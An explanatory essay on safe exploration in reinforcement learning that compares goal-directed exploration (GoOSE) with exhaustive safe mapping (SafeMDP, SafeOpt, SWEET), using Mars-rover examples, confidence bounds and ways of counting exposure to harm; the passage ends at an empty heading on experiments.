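# Does goal-directed exploration reduce exposure to harm compared with exhaustive mapping?

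## Exploration, safe sets and how exposure is counted

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an environment with unknown hazards without coming to harm. Researchers often use the example of a planetary rover that has to reach a certain point across ground nobody has surveyed in detail. A slope that is too steep can damage or strand it. The rover can check the slopes between itself and the target, detour where it has to, and stop investigating once it has a safe path. Alternatively, it can survey all the ground within reach and then plan the drive.

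*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directed exploration and exhaustive mapping as separate objectives with separate guarantees. In goal-directed exploration, the agent gathers only the information it needs for a given task and stops when it can do the task. In exhaustive mapping, the agent explores until it knows everything it can reach to a set accuracy, whatever the task.

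On the goal-directed course, the rover drives less and touches less ground, which may reduce its exposure to harm, but a rover that has seen little of the terrain may also misjudge it. The answer also depends on whether "less harm" means fewer measurements, a shorter drive, fewer accidents or milder ones, which do not always go together. Settling the question requires a more exact description of the rover's situation.

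### States, actions and an unknown constraint

The usual formal model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward, which is a number for how good each state is. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built an MDP from a digital terrain model of Mars. Each state was one square metre of an area 120 metres by 70, and a rover could move up, down, left or right.

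A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the reward that the agent can expect over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V = E[ r(x₀) + γ r(x₁) + γ² r(x₂) + … ]

In reinforcement learning, an agent that does not know the rewards or transitions beforehand searches for a high-value policy by trial and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning places no limit on the number of bad outcomes during this search. That is acceptable in a video game, where losing a life does no lasting harm, but not for a rover that no one can repair.

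So the model needs a safety constraint. Let q(x) be the safety score of state x, and call x safe if q(x) ≥ 0. The agent does not know q in advance and learns about it from noisy measurements. Entering an unsafe state is a violation. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, used Martian terrain with a slope limit of 29 degrees, which amounts to setting q(x) = tan 29° − tan α(x), where α(x) is the slope at x. Flat ground then scores about 0.55, a 29-degree slope scores zero, and anything steeper scores below zero. One-sixth of their map was too steep.

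Most work in this line assumes that the agent knows how its actions will move it and that only q is unknown. This is a simplification, since real rovers skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) lets an action lead to any of several states with known probabilities, so the agent has to allow for ending up somewhere it did not intend.

### What the agent must know before it starts

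A learner that knows nothing about its environment cannot guarantee its own safety. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the task "hopeless" without assumptions, and the guarantee depends mainly on two of them.

One requirement is a safe starting set, which is at least one state that the agent knows to be safe before it has measured anything. For a rover, this might be the flat patch where it landed. Without a safe starting set, the agent's first step could violate the safety constraint.

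The other is some regularity in q. If the safety score could jump arbitrarily from one square metre to the next, and the rover could measure only the ground it stood on, it could find out whether the next square was safe only by driving onto it. If similar places have similar scores, the rover can instead learn about a place from its neighbours. Sui and colleagues give a medical parallel. A physician who wants to try new therapies on a patient can start with ones that resemble a therapy known to be safe, and move on to less similar ones as the results come in.

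Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) formalize the need for regularity in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, where the agent knows the constraint but not the transitions. They prove that once the safe region is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if the model improves outside the region. Since all the data come from inside, the environment must have some continuity that allows those data to improve the model outside.

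The starting set is easier to replace. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy obtained from old data or a simulator. The agent can fall back on this policy whenever its own plan looks too risky. The guarantee still depends on this prior knowledge being right.

### From measurements to bounds

The agent next needs to use a few noisy measurements to draw conclusions about places it has not visited. The common tool is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its user specifies a mean function and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values of q at two places are correlated. In the 2016 rover experiment, Turchetta and colleagues modelled the height of the ground with a Gaussian process, using a length-scale of 14.5 metres for the correlation between heights, and derived the slopes from the heights.

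After some measurements, the Gaussian process yields for every state x a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near the measured places and large far from them. From these come a lower and an upper bound on the safety score:

l(x) = μ(x) − β σ(x)  and  u(x) = μ(x) + β σ(x)

If a state has an estimate of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and β is 3, its score lies between 0 and 0.6, so the state only just passes. If another measurement nearby halves the standard deviation without changing the estimate, the bounds become 0.15 and 0.45. In practice, the algorithms keep the tightest bounds found so far, so a state that has been certified stays certified.

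The multiplier β decides how far one can trust the bounds. Prajapat and colleagues use a known result that, with

β = B + 4ς √(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

the true score lies within the bounds at every state and after every measurement, all at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here B limits how rough q can be, ς is the size of the measurement noise, γₙ is the most information that n measurements could carry about q (it has nothing to do with the discount factor), and δ is the chance of failure that the user will accept.

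Experimenters tend not to use the theorem's value for the scaling constant, because it makes the agent very cautious. Turchetta and colleagues fixed the constant at 2 in their 2016 experiment, and explained that this aims for safety at each individual step, whereas the theorem covers all the steps in a run jointly. Even a small risk per step can add up over the hundreds of steps a rover takes, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't quite describe the rover's behaviour in the experiment.

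Gaussian processes are also slow, because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues replace them with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same small amount of time per update however much data the agent has. The weighted average gives upper and lower bounds of the same kind, and the rest of the reasoning still applies.

### Certifying the neighbours

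Regularity often enters a second time, as a Lipschitz constant L. This is a limit on how fast the score can change with distance. If d(x, z) is the distance between two states, then

|q(x) − q(z)| ≤ L · d(x, z).

Suppose the agent knows that the score q(z) at a state z is at least l(z). The score can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so q(x) at another state x is at least l(z) − L · d(x, z). If this lower bound is zero or more, the agent can certify x as safe without visiting it.

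If L = 1 and the lower bound l(z) is 0.5, every point within 0.5 of z is certified. The agent can drive to the edge of that circle, measure again, and certify a new circle around the new point if the score there is high enough. In general, the radius is l(z)/L. Rougher terrain has a larger L, so the circles are smaller and the agent needs more measurements to cover the same ground. With L = 2, the same lower bound certifies only points within 0.25 of z.

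In the same example, the method fails if the agent assumes L = 1 and the terrain really has L = 2, because the agent then certifies the ring between 0.25 and 0.5 as safe without justification. The model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions about the environment are wrong, and following the algorithm carefully does not correct this. Researchers differ on how serious the problem is. Murali and colleagues consider the Lipschitz constant fairly intuitive to estimate from data. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, found it hard to estimate for an unknown function, and in their experiments used only the Gaussian process bounds to decide which states were safe.

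### The safe set and the optimistic set

The bounds define two sets of states. The safe set, which many papers call the pessimistic safe set, contains the states that the data so far show to be safe with high probability. These are the states with l(x) ≥ 0, plus any neighbours that the Lipschitz rule certifies. The optimistic set contains the states that the data have not yet shown to be unsafe, which are those with u(x) ≥ 0. As long as the bounds hold, the safe set contains only truly safe states, and the optimistic set contains every truly safe state.

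A square whose score lies between 0.2 and 0.6 belongs to both sets, and the rover may drive on it. A square with bounds of −0.5 and −0.1 belongs to neither. A square with bounds of −0.3 and 0.4 is in the optimistic set only. It may be safe, but the rover may not enter it yet. The rover explores by taking measurements from inside the safe set until it can place such squares in both sets or neither. Because the measurements are noisy, the agent can never determine q exactly, so it works to a tolerance ε and stops measuring any state whose bounds are less than ε apart.

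Exhaustive mapping keeps measuring until it has resolved every uncertain state that it can resolve safely. Goal-directed exploration, such as the GoOSE algorithm from the 2019 paper, resolves only the uncertain states that matter for the task. Both take their measurements inside the safe set, so they can offer the same formal guarantee against violations while visiting very different numbers of states.

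### Getting back out

A state can be safe in itself and still be a bad place to go if the agent cannot leave it. The terrain in the 2016 experiment had a crater in one corner. The rover could go down slopes that it could not climb, so the safety of a move depended on its direction, and a rover that entered the crater could not get out.

Turchetta and colleagues therefore require that the agent be able to reach a state and return from it through safe states. To check the return condition, the algorithm works backwards from the set of states that the agent already uses. It adds every certified state from which a single action leads into that set, then repeats this step with the enlarged set until it can add no more states. A ledge two moves from the landing site is added in the second round. The crater floor is never added, however flat it is, so the rover stays out. The excluded states include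 traps, from which the agent cannot return or recover.

The experiment also included a version of the algorithm that respected the slope limit but ignored the return condition. It soon reached a state with no safe path to its next measurement and explored very little. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) reports a similar result, also on simulated Mars terrain. An explorer without safety rules promptly got stuck in a crater, while the safe explorer, set to a conservative safety level of 0.98, explored more of the terrain. Caution can thus increase how much an agent learns, at least where the hazard ends the exploration.

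Returning is harder to guarantee when movement is uncertain. For a rover that skids, Shinde and colleagues require a return path that stays on safe ground wherever the rover skids. They impose a matching condition on the outward path, since the rover can also slide off course before it arrives.

### Four ways to count exposure

Exposure is contact with possible harm during learning. The literature counts it in several ways, often without remarking on the choice.

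The most common measure of exposure is the number of observations, because the theorems bound it. Distance travelled is a separate measure. Turchetta and colleagues count measurements and movement steps separately in the 2016 paper and note that there are typically far more steps, since the most informative place to measure next may be on the other side of the safe set. In Murali and colleagues, the worst-case bound on the number of moves is the number of measurements multiplied by D, the longest trip between any two certified states.

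A third measure, the number of violations, comes closer to what people mean by harm. But it counts a rover that tries a slope one degree over the limit the same as one that drives off a cliff, so a full account also needs the severity of each violation.

These measures can rank the same methods differently. In the 2019 paper, Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SEO, an earlier algorithm that also heads for a goal, in 64 simulated Mars scenarios. They expressed both as a percentage of what SafeMDP, the exhaustive mapper from 2016, required:

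| Measure, relative to SafeMDP | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Observations before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration path | 12.7% | 0.7% |

GoOSE needed about a fifth fewer observations than SEO, but its exploration path cost was roughly eighteen times as high. Each algorithm did best on the quantity it was designed to reduce. Both did better than the exhaustive mapper on both measures, but neither measure is a count of accidents.

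Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with a Gaussian process method, counting both observations and violations. Their algorithm expands its safe set more cautiously and so uses more iterations. On the Martian terrain, it had no violations and the other method had one. A single violation on a single map is weak evidence about which algorithm is safer, but it does show that the method that uses fewer iterations can have more violations.

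Expected harm puts the chance and the severity of a violation together. If the agent makes n visits to states, and visit i has a probability pᵢ of being a violation and a severity sᵢ if it is one, then

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ.

Suppose a direct route makes 40 visits, each with a 1% chance of a violation of severity 10, and a survey makes 400 visits, each with a 0.1% chance of a violation of severity 2. Both have 0.4 expected violations, but the expected harm is 4 for the direct route and 0.8 for the survey. If the survey had the same chance and severity per visit as the direct route, its expected harm would be 40. The number of visits alone determines which strategy has the lower expected harm only if chance and severity are the same for both, and there is no general reason why they should be.

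Wendl and colleagues use a similar formula. In their constrained MDP, every state and action has a cost, and the expected sum of the costs, with later ones discounted, must stay under a budget. If the cost is the severity of any violation, or zero if there is none, and the costs are not discounted, this sum is the expected harm above. Murali and colleagues object to guarantees that hold only in expectation because a single violation may be enough to cause the harm. Their objection is reasonable, since an expected sum gives a 1% chance of a loss of 100 the same weight as a certain loss of 1, and the owner of an irreplaceable rover may not consider them equal. One can address this by assigning the loss of the rover a much higher severity, or by limiting the probability of any violation at all, as the safe-set methods do.

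### The same choice in active learning and red teaming

Like a rover, any learner has to decide when it has enough information if each observation uses resources, may cause damage, and may not be relevant to the task.

In active learning, a machine learning system chooses which data to collect, usually because each data point is hard to obtain. It can choose points that improve its model everywhere or points that help determine one particular prediction. When the data come from a physical system, a badly chosen point can cause damage. Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined a rule for choosing informative points with a classifier that separates safe regions from unsafe ones, derived an upper limit on the probability of failure, and tested the method on holding a pendulum upright. There are no paths to drive here, so exposure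 can be measured in observations and failures but not in distance.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before others do. With an AI model, testers write prompts or set up situations that might draw out harmful answers or actions. Unlike the rover, the tester is looking for violations. A red team can concentrate on one suspected weakness, such as whether a model that handles a company's email will forward passwords to a stranger. Or it can try to maximize coverage, the share of all the topics and techniques it can list that it actually tests. The tests themselves can cause harm if the email account is real. Harm can also come from a weakness that the team never looked for and that someone else finds after release.

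## The case for mapping the whole environment

A rover that has measured only the ground along its route has no data on a crater 50 metres to the side. This does no harm while the rover keeps to the route. But if a rockfall blocks the way, the rover has to turn onto ground it has never measured, and it may not have enough power left for a careful survey. A full map would already show which detours are safe.

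Yang and colleagues formalize part of this argument. They show that the best model an agent can build by fully exploring a safe region is at least as precise everywhere, even outside that region, as the best model it can build by fully exploring a smaller safe region within it. A more precise model lets the agent certify a larger region as safe and so collect more data. This repeats until neither the region nor the model can improve. An agent that stops exploring as soon as it can do its task ends this process early.

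Tasks also change. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out that engineers often redesign a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want. Each new version is a new task, and an agent that collected only the data needed for the old version may have to explore the environment again.

The definition of harm can also change. This may be the best argument for a map, because a goal-directed agent uses the current definition to decide what it can ignore. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, mention cellular networks, whose operators watch many performance measures and have to limit power consumption. Suppose an agent learns to run such a network under a power limit, and a regulator later limits dropped calls as well. If the agent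 has tried only the settings that looked good for its original task, it may have no data on the settings that drop the fewest calls. If it has learned how the network responds to every setting it could safely try, the operator can estimate the dropped calls under any plan by computer instead of experimenting on customers again.

### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt for problems in which the agent picks from a finite list of options, such as therapies or movie recommendations, and can try any safe one next without travelling. An unknown function f measures how good each option is, and an option x is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is a threshold the user sets.

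SafeOpt begins with a safe starting set. In each round, it updates its bounds on f, certifies new options with the Lipschitz rule, and looks for two kinds of certified option. Expanders could enlarge the safe set if their values turned out to be as high as their upper bounds. Possible maximizers have an upper bound at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set, so any of them might be the best choice. SafeOpt tries whichever expander or possible maximizer has the widest gap between its bounds, then uses the measurement in the next round.

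With h = 0 and L = 1, an option at the edge of the safe set with bounds of 0.1 and 0.6 certifies everything within 0.1 of it. A true score of 0.6 would certify everything within 0.6, so the option is an expander if any option within that distance is still uncertified. An option deep inside the safe set might have bounds of 0.2 and 0.9. The agent knows less about this option, but another trial there cannot enlarge the safe set if the set already contains everything within 0.9 of it. SafeOpt ignores such an option unless it might be the best one.

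The user can stop when no expander or possible maximizer has a gap wider than a tolerance ε. SafeOpt then recommends the option with the highest lower bound.

SafeOpt's goal is to find the best option, but it also spends some trials just to enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared it with Safe-UCB, which always tries the certified option with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 safe starting points each, Safe-UCB did worse on average after 100 trials. In some runs it neglected options at the edge of the safe set because they scored only just above the threshold, and it got stuck at a local optimum.

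The difference was smaller on real data. With movie ratings, SafeOpt reached a slightly larger set of movies than Safe-UCB. With recordings of rats' muscle responses to spinal stimulation, the two methods achieved very close average responses. Safe-UCB is also a crude baseline, since a goal-directed method such as GoOSE enlarges the safe set where its goal requires it.

### SafeMDP

SafeMDP extends SafeOpt to an agent that must move from state to state. Turchetta and colleagues left out SafeOpt's search for possible maximizers, so SafeMDP explores only to enlarge the safe set.

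In each round, SafeMDP certifies states as SafeOpt does, but keeps only those that the agent can reach and return from. Among these it picks the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, and sends the agent there along the shortest safe path. The agent takes a measurement, which updates the bounds for the next round. SafeMDP stops when no expander with a gap wider than ε remains.

In the 2016 Mars experiment, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. It did not certify some safe ground near the crater, because the Gaussian process needed more data there. Turchetta and colleagues also ran a variant that measured the most uncertain safe move each time, whether or not this could enlarge the safe set. This variant was also safe, but it covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds. Even an exhaustive mapper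 therefore has to be selective about where it measures. An explorer that moved at random and one that ignored the slope limit both eventually attempted an unsafe move.

### What completeness guarantees

Turchetta and colleagues define the most that any safe explorer could hope to find. Suppose the agent knows the safety score of every state in a set S to within ε. Let R_ε(S) be the set of states that it can then certify, reach in at most one step from S, and return from. The agent can apply this rule to its starting set S₀, then to the result, and so on until the set stops growing. The final set, written R̄_ε(S₀), is the largest that any algorithm can certify at this accuracy without entering an unsafe state. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has a safe set Ŝ such that

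R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝ ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

The left half means the agent has certified everything it could at accuracy ε. The right half means a safe explorer with perfect measurements could reach everything the agent has certified.

The proof relies on the fact that the safe set cannot stay the same indefinitely if it can still grow. While the set stays the same, the agent keeps measuring its most uncertain expanders. A fixed set of states holds limited information, so the widest gap eventually drops below ε. By then, either the set can grow or there is nothing left to add. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several safety constraints, uses this argument to derive a number of trials within which the safe set must grow if it can. However, the theorem's bound on the number of measurements needed for complete exploration rises with the size of the reachable region,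 and halving ε multiplies the bound by at least four.

For SafeOpt, completeness means that the agent does not miss the best reachable safe choice. After enough trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, the recommended option x̂ satisfies

f(x̂) ≥ f*_ε − ε,

where f*_ε is the highest score in R̄_ε(S₀), defined here without the travel conditions. If a physician used SafeOpt to choose a therapy, no therapy in that set would be better than the recommended one by more than ε.

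The guarantee does not cover safe options that the agent cannot reach safely. If a ring of steep ground surrounds a flat plateau, a rover that starts outside the ring may never certify the plateau as safe. Yang and colleagues note that the safe region can have several separate pieces and exploration will probably end in the piece where it began. To explore another piece, the agent must start again inside it. Sui and colleagues accept that no safe algorithm can guarantee finding the best option overall. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) likewise targets the best option within the largest set reachable from the safe starting point.

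### Exploring before the task is known

SafeOpt and SafeMDP map a safety score. A more ambitious map records how the environment responds to each action, so the agent can plan for any task. Reward-free exploration, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, aims to build such a map. In the exploration phase, the agent acts without any reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the recorded data alone.

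Their algorithm gives the agent an artificial reward for reaching one particular state at one particular step, and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that reach it often. It does this for every state and every step. It then changes each policy so that the agent acts at random once it arrives, and pools all the policies. It runs policies drawn at random from the pool and estimates the transition probabilities from the records. The resulting dataset supports near-optimal plans for any number of reward functions, including ones an engineer writes after seeing the results of earlier ones. Collecting the dataset takes more episodes than learning a single task.

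Some states are nearly impossible to reach, so the agent can collect little data about them. Jin and colleagues ignore any state that every policy has only a very small probability of reaching. They can do this because each reward lies between 0 and 1, so a state that the agent enters once in a million episodes adds almost nothing to a policy's value. This reasoning is weaker for harm. If entering that state destroys a rover worth a million times the reward of an ordinary step, the expected loss per episode equals the reward of one ordinary step. Rescaling the rewards so that the loss counts as 1 would require the allowed error, ε, to be about a million times smaller, and the number of episodes grows with 1/ε².

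Their algorithm also has no safety constraint. It is designed to try every action in every state it can reach with reasonable probability, so a rover using it would drive off cliffs while mapping the terrain.

### SWEET

Huang and colleagues add safety to reward-free exploration with a framework called SWEET. They use a constrained MDP, in which a policy is safe if its expected total cost in an episode is at most a limit τ. They scale the costs so that the total in any episode is at most 1.

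The agent knows the cost function but not the transitions. It also has a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, where κ is a known positive margin. With a finite number of states, exploration proceeds as follows:

1. The agent runs a policy for one episode, beginning with the baseline, and updates its estimate of the transition probabilities.
2. For each policy π, it uses the estimated transitions to compute an expected cost Ĉ(π). It also computes U(π), an upper bound on how far such an estimate can be from the truth.
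3. It certifies π as safe if Ĉ(π) + U(π) ≤ τ. Until Ĉ + U for the baseline has fallen below τ − κ/2, it certifies only the baseline.
4. It picks the certified policy with the largest U, which is the one it knows least about, and runs that policy in the next episode.
5. It stops when even the largest U among the certified policies is below a preset threshold T.

Suppose τ is 0.10 and the agent already has an accurate estimate for the baseline. Policy A has an estimated cost of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.03, for a total of 0.08. Policy B has an estimated cost of 0.04 but an uncertainty of 0.09, for a total of 0.13. Policy C has an estimated cost of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.07, for a total of 0.09. The agent certifies A and C, and runs C because it can learn more from C than from A. If B and C pass through many of the same states, running C may reduce B's uncertainty to 0.05. B's total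 would then be 0.09, so the agent could certify B too.

After exploration, the agent receives a reward function and a new safety constraint with cost function c* and limit τ*. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost under c*, plus U, is at most τ*. It needs no further contact with the environment.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs during exploration has an expected cost of at most τ. They also prove that, for any reward function and any new constraint that a policy can meet with a margin, the final policy meets the constraint and comes within ε of the best reward possible under it.

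They call the first result "zero constraint violation", but the constraint applies to a policy's expected cost, not to what happens in each episode. If driving onto too steep a slope has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, a limit of 0.10 allows the rover to do this in one episode out of ten on average. SafeMDP's guarantee against any violation is much stricter.

### Why knowledge carries over to a new constraint

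SWEET's agent learns transitions, which stay the same when the definition of harm changes. Once the agent can predict where a policy will lead, it can add up any cost along the way, such as power consumption or dropped calls. U therefore bounds the error for every possible cost or reward function, not only the one used during exploration.

However, the agent has run only policies that were safe under the old constraint, and the best policy under the new one may be among those the old one ruled out. Huang and colleagues address this by mixing policies. For example, if a forbidden policy crosses steep ground, the agent could choose at random before each episode, following that policy 1% of the time and the baseline 99% of the time. If the forbidden policy's share is small enough, the mixture's expected harm is low enough for the agent to certify it as safe.

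They choose U so that the uncertainty of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the uncertainties of its parts. The mixture's uncertainty is therefore at least 1% of the forbidden policy's. When exploration stops, every certified policy, including the mixture, has an uncertainty of at most T, so the forbidden policy's uncertainty is at most 100T. With κ = 0.04, the proof guarantees that every forbidden policy can have a share of at least 1%. SWEET sets T low enough in advance to make up for the loss of precision.

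The agent can learn about forbidden behaviour because the old constraint allows a little of it. If the limit τ falls from 0.10 to 0.001 and the safety margins shrink in proportion, the bound on the number of episodes grows at least 10,000-fold. At a limit of zero, the baseline could not have any margin, so the argument would not work.

SafeMDP's map adapts less well to a new definition of harm. The rover in the 2016 experiment had a slope limit of 25 degrees. If its operators lowered the limit to 20, the rover could compare its existing bounds with the new limit, though it might need more measurements in the interior of the safe set, where SafeMDP does not need precise estimates. If they raised the limit to 28, the rover would have to explore again, because it had stayed off slopes steeper than 25 degrees.

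### The assumptions behind the map

SWEET depends on the baseline policy from the first episode onward. Huang and colleagues consider this reasonable because many engineering systems already run on rules that people have checked, or on the judgment of experts. That may be true of a cellular network, but it is harder to argue for a machine in an environment where no similar machine has operated, which is also where a map would be most valuable.

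In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) present an agent that explores safely once and can then plan for any weighting of several objectives, such as speed and energy use. It learns safety costs from noisy observations, and its guarantee depends on whether it starts with a strictly safe policy. If it has such a policy but doesn't know the policy's cost, it can run the policy repeatedly to estimate that cost without violating any constraints. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens from zero violation to a total violation that stays below a constant however long the agent explores. Even that limited violation may be too much for an owner with only one rover. The safety constraints also stay the same between exploration and planning, so the result covers changes in the task but not in the definition of harm.

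The safety margin also matters. The title of the SWEET paper claims "nearly no additional sample complexity", but this treats the margin as a constant. The bound on the number of episodes contains a factor of 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. If Δ is 0.1, the factor is 100. A new constraint with an equally narrow margin can add another factor of 100. These are upper bounds, so the actual number of episodes may be lower, but safety requires almost no extra episodes only where the limit is easy to meet.

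SWEET's agent also has to know the cost function. The agent in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) explores without rewards and receives only noisy signals of each state's cost. The aim is to keep violations small rather than rule them out. The measure adds up how far each step exceeds the limit, so a very safe step cannot cancel out a dangerous one.

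Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, raise a similar objection to SafeMDP. They consider it restrictive to assume that the agent knows its transitions and has a predefined safety function. Their algorithm needs neither. It treats a state as safe if the agent is certain to be able to return from it to a known safe state, and it infers the possible results of an untried action from the results of similar actions. This definition of safety suits a quadrotor that has to be able to return to a hover, but it also counts a state as safe if it damages the quadrotor without preventing its return.

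Any map can contain only the hazards that the agent's sensors and cost function register. A slope map shows a flat patch of soft sand as safe. A transition map does better if the sand slows the rover, because the slowdown appears in the rover's recorded movements. But if the sand wears out a bearing that no sensor monitors, the damage does not appear in the data, so no later cost function can account for it. SWEET can adopt a new definition of harm only if the new cost depends on states and actions that the agent recorded.

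A map can also go out of date. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adapts SafeOpt to safety conditions that change over time. The algorithm subtracts an extra allowance for change when it calculates how far a measurement could enlarge the safe set. If conditions change quickly, the agent may have to remeasure the areas it mapped first before it has finished the map.

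## The case for exploring only what the task needs

Suppose a rover has to cross a square area 100 metres on each side. If each square metre counts as one state, the area has 10,000 states, but a corridor ten metres wide from one side to the other has only 1,000. A rover that maps everything it can reach takes most of its measurements on ground it will never drive over. That share grows with the area, because doubling the sides quadruples the number of states but only doubles the length of a corridor of the same width.

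Turchetta and colleagues make this case in their 2019 paper on GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). Earlier methods, including SafeOpt and its successor StageOpt, explore the whole safe set whether or not the task requires it. In one of the paper's examples, StageOpt keeps measuring choices close to the safety threshold even after the data have certified the best choice as safe. The same function measures safety and quality in this example, so the choices near the threshold are also the worst ones. Measuring them is wasteful and riskier than measuring elsewhere, because a choice that only just passes will fail if the bounds are slightly wrong.

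### How GoOSE works

GoOSE adds safety checks to an existing algorithm that does not account for safety, which Turchetta and colleagues call the oracle. The oracle suggests what to try next. GoOSE checks whether that choice is safe, and collects more safety data if there is not yet enough to decide. For a rover with a fixed destination, the destination takes the place of the oracle.

The algorithm runs as follows:

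1. GoOSE begins with the safe starting set as its safe set, and with every state in its optimistic set.
2. The oracle proposes a target from the optimistic set.
3. If the target is in the safe set, the agent goes there and measures how good it is. The oracle uses the result to make its next proposal.
4. If the target is not in the safe set, GoOSE lists the certified states whose bounds are still more than ε apart.
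5. It takes the uncertain states, which are in the optimistic set but not yet certified, and ranks them with a heuristic h. A high value of h means that a state matters for reaching the target.
6. It goes down the ranking until it finds an uncertain state z that a listed state x could certify. This requires u(x) − L · d(x, z) ≥ 0, the same test that picks out SafeOpt's expanders.
7. Of all the listed states that could certify a state of that rank, the agent measures the one with the widest gap between its bounds.
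8. GoOSE updates the bounds and both sets. If the target is still uncertain, it goes back to step 4. If the target has entered the safe set, the agent proceeds as in step 3. If the target has dropped out of the optimistic set, the oracle has to propose another.

Imagine a rover on a straight west-to-east track where the safety score changes by at most 0.1 per metre. The rover has certified the ground within 5 metres of its landing site, and its target is 20 metres east. The heuristic ranks uncertain points by how close they are to the target. At the eastern edge of the certified ground, the score lies between 0 and 1.0. At the western edge, it lies between 0 and 1.2, and no other certified point has an upper bound above 1.0.

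A score of 1.0 at the eastern edge would certify everything within 10 metres of it, including the point 15 metres east. That falls short of the target, but no other certified point could certify ground closer to it, so the rover measures at the eastern edge. If the new lower bound there is 0.6, the rover can certify the track up to 11 metres east and continue from there. It does not need to measure at the western edge, although the ground there is more uncertain.

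The user chooses the heuristic. Turchetta and colleagues suggest scoring each uncertain state by the length of the shortest path from it to the target through the optimistic set. For their rover experiments, they multiplied this length by a factor κ greater than 1 and added the distance from the start to the uncertain state over certified ground. Suppose point A is 30 metres from the start and 50 from the target, while point B is 60 from the start and 30 from the target. The route through A is shorter, at 80 metres against 90. With κ = 2, however, A scores 130 and B scores 120, so the rover investigates B first. This helps it find a safe path early, even if that path is not the shortest.

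### SafeMDP as a special case

If the heuristic gives every state the same value, all uncertain states have equal priority. The agent then measures the most uncertain certified state whose measurement could certify at least one uncertain state, which is how the exhaustive mapper SafeMDP chooses its measurements. On the straight track, the rover would start at the western edge, where the gap is 1.2, and move away from its target. The two strategies can therefore use nearly the same algorithm, including the same safety checks, but they differ in which uncertain states they prioritize and when the agent may stop.

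GoOSE also has an advantage that does not depend on a goal. The 2016 version of SafeMDP (Turchetta et al.) extends its safe set by one step after each measurement, while GoOSE keeps extending its set until it can certify nothing more from the same data. In a chain of m states where each lower bound is high enough to certify the next state, SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to certify the whole chain and GoOSE needs one. Both methods eventually reach the same safe set, but GoOSE's faster certification may account for some of its savings over SafeMDP.

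### The guarantee

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, GoOSE visits only safe states. They also limit the number of safety measurements it can take. Let N be the number of states in R̄₀(S₀), the region that a safe explorer with perfect measurements could reach. In the notation used for the confidence bounds, GoOSE needs at most t* safety measurements, where t* is the smallest whole number for which

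t* / (β² γ) ≥ C · N / ε².

Here β is the multiplier in the bounds, γ is the most information that t* measurements could provide, and C is a constant that depends on the noise. After at most t* measurements, GoOSE would have certified everything in R̄_ε(S₀), the same complete map that SafeMDP produces.

The proof relies on a limit to how many times GoOSE measures each state. After t measurements in total, n of them at the same state, the gap between that state's bounds is at most β √(C γ / n). When n is large enough, the gap falls to ε or less and GoOSE stops measuring that state, as in step 4. Multiplying the limit for each state by N gives the limit for the whole region.

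This argument doesn't depend on the order of the measurements, so the guarantee holds for every heuristic. A poor heuristic could send the rover away from its target and waste many measurements, but the rover will still find a path to the target if measurements of accuracy ε can certify one.

The theorem does not prove that having a goal reduces exploration, because its limit is the same for a constant heuristic and grows with the size of the reachable region, even if the task needs only a narrow path through it. GoOSE gets close to the limit only if its targets require that much exploration. This can happen when a target looks reachable but isn't, because GoOSE may have to rule out every possible route before it stops trying to reach it.

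A corollary shows that if the oracle always makes the same choice from the same data, its choices under GoOSE match those it would have made if given a suitable safe set from the start. That set lies between R̄_ε(S₀) and R̄₀(S₀). So an oracle that is guaranteed to approach the best choice in a given set keeps that guarantee under GoOSE, which adds at most t* safety measurements.

### Experiments with GoOSE

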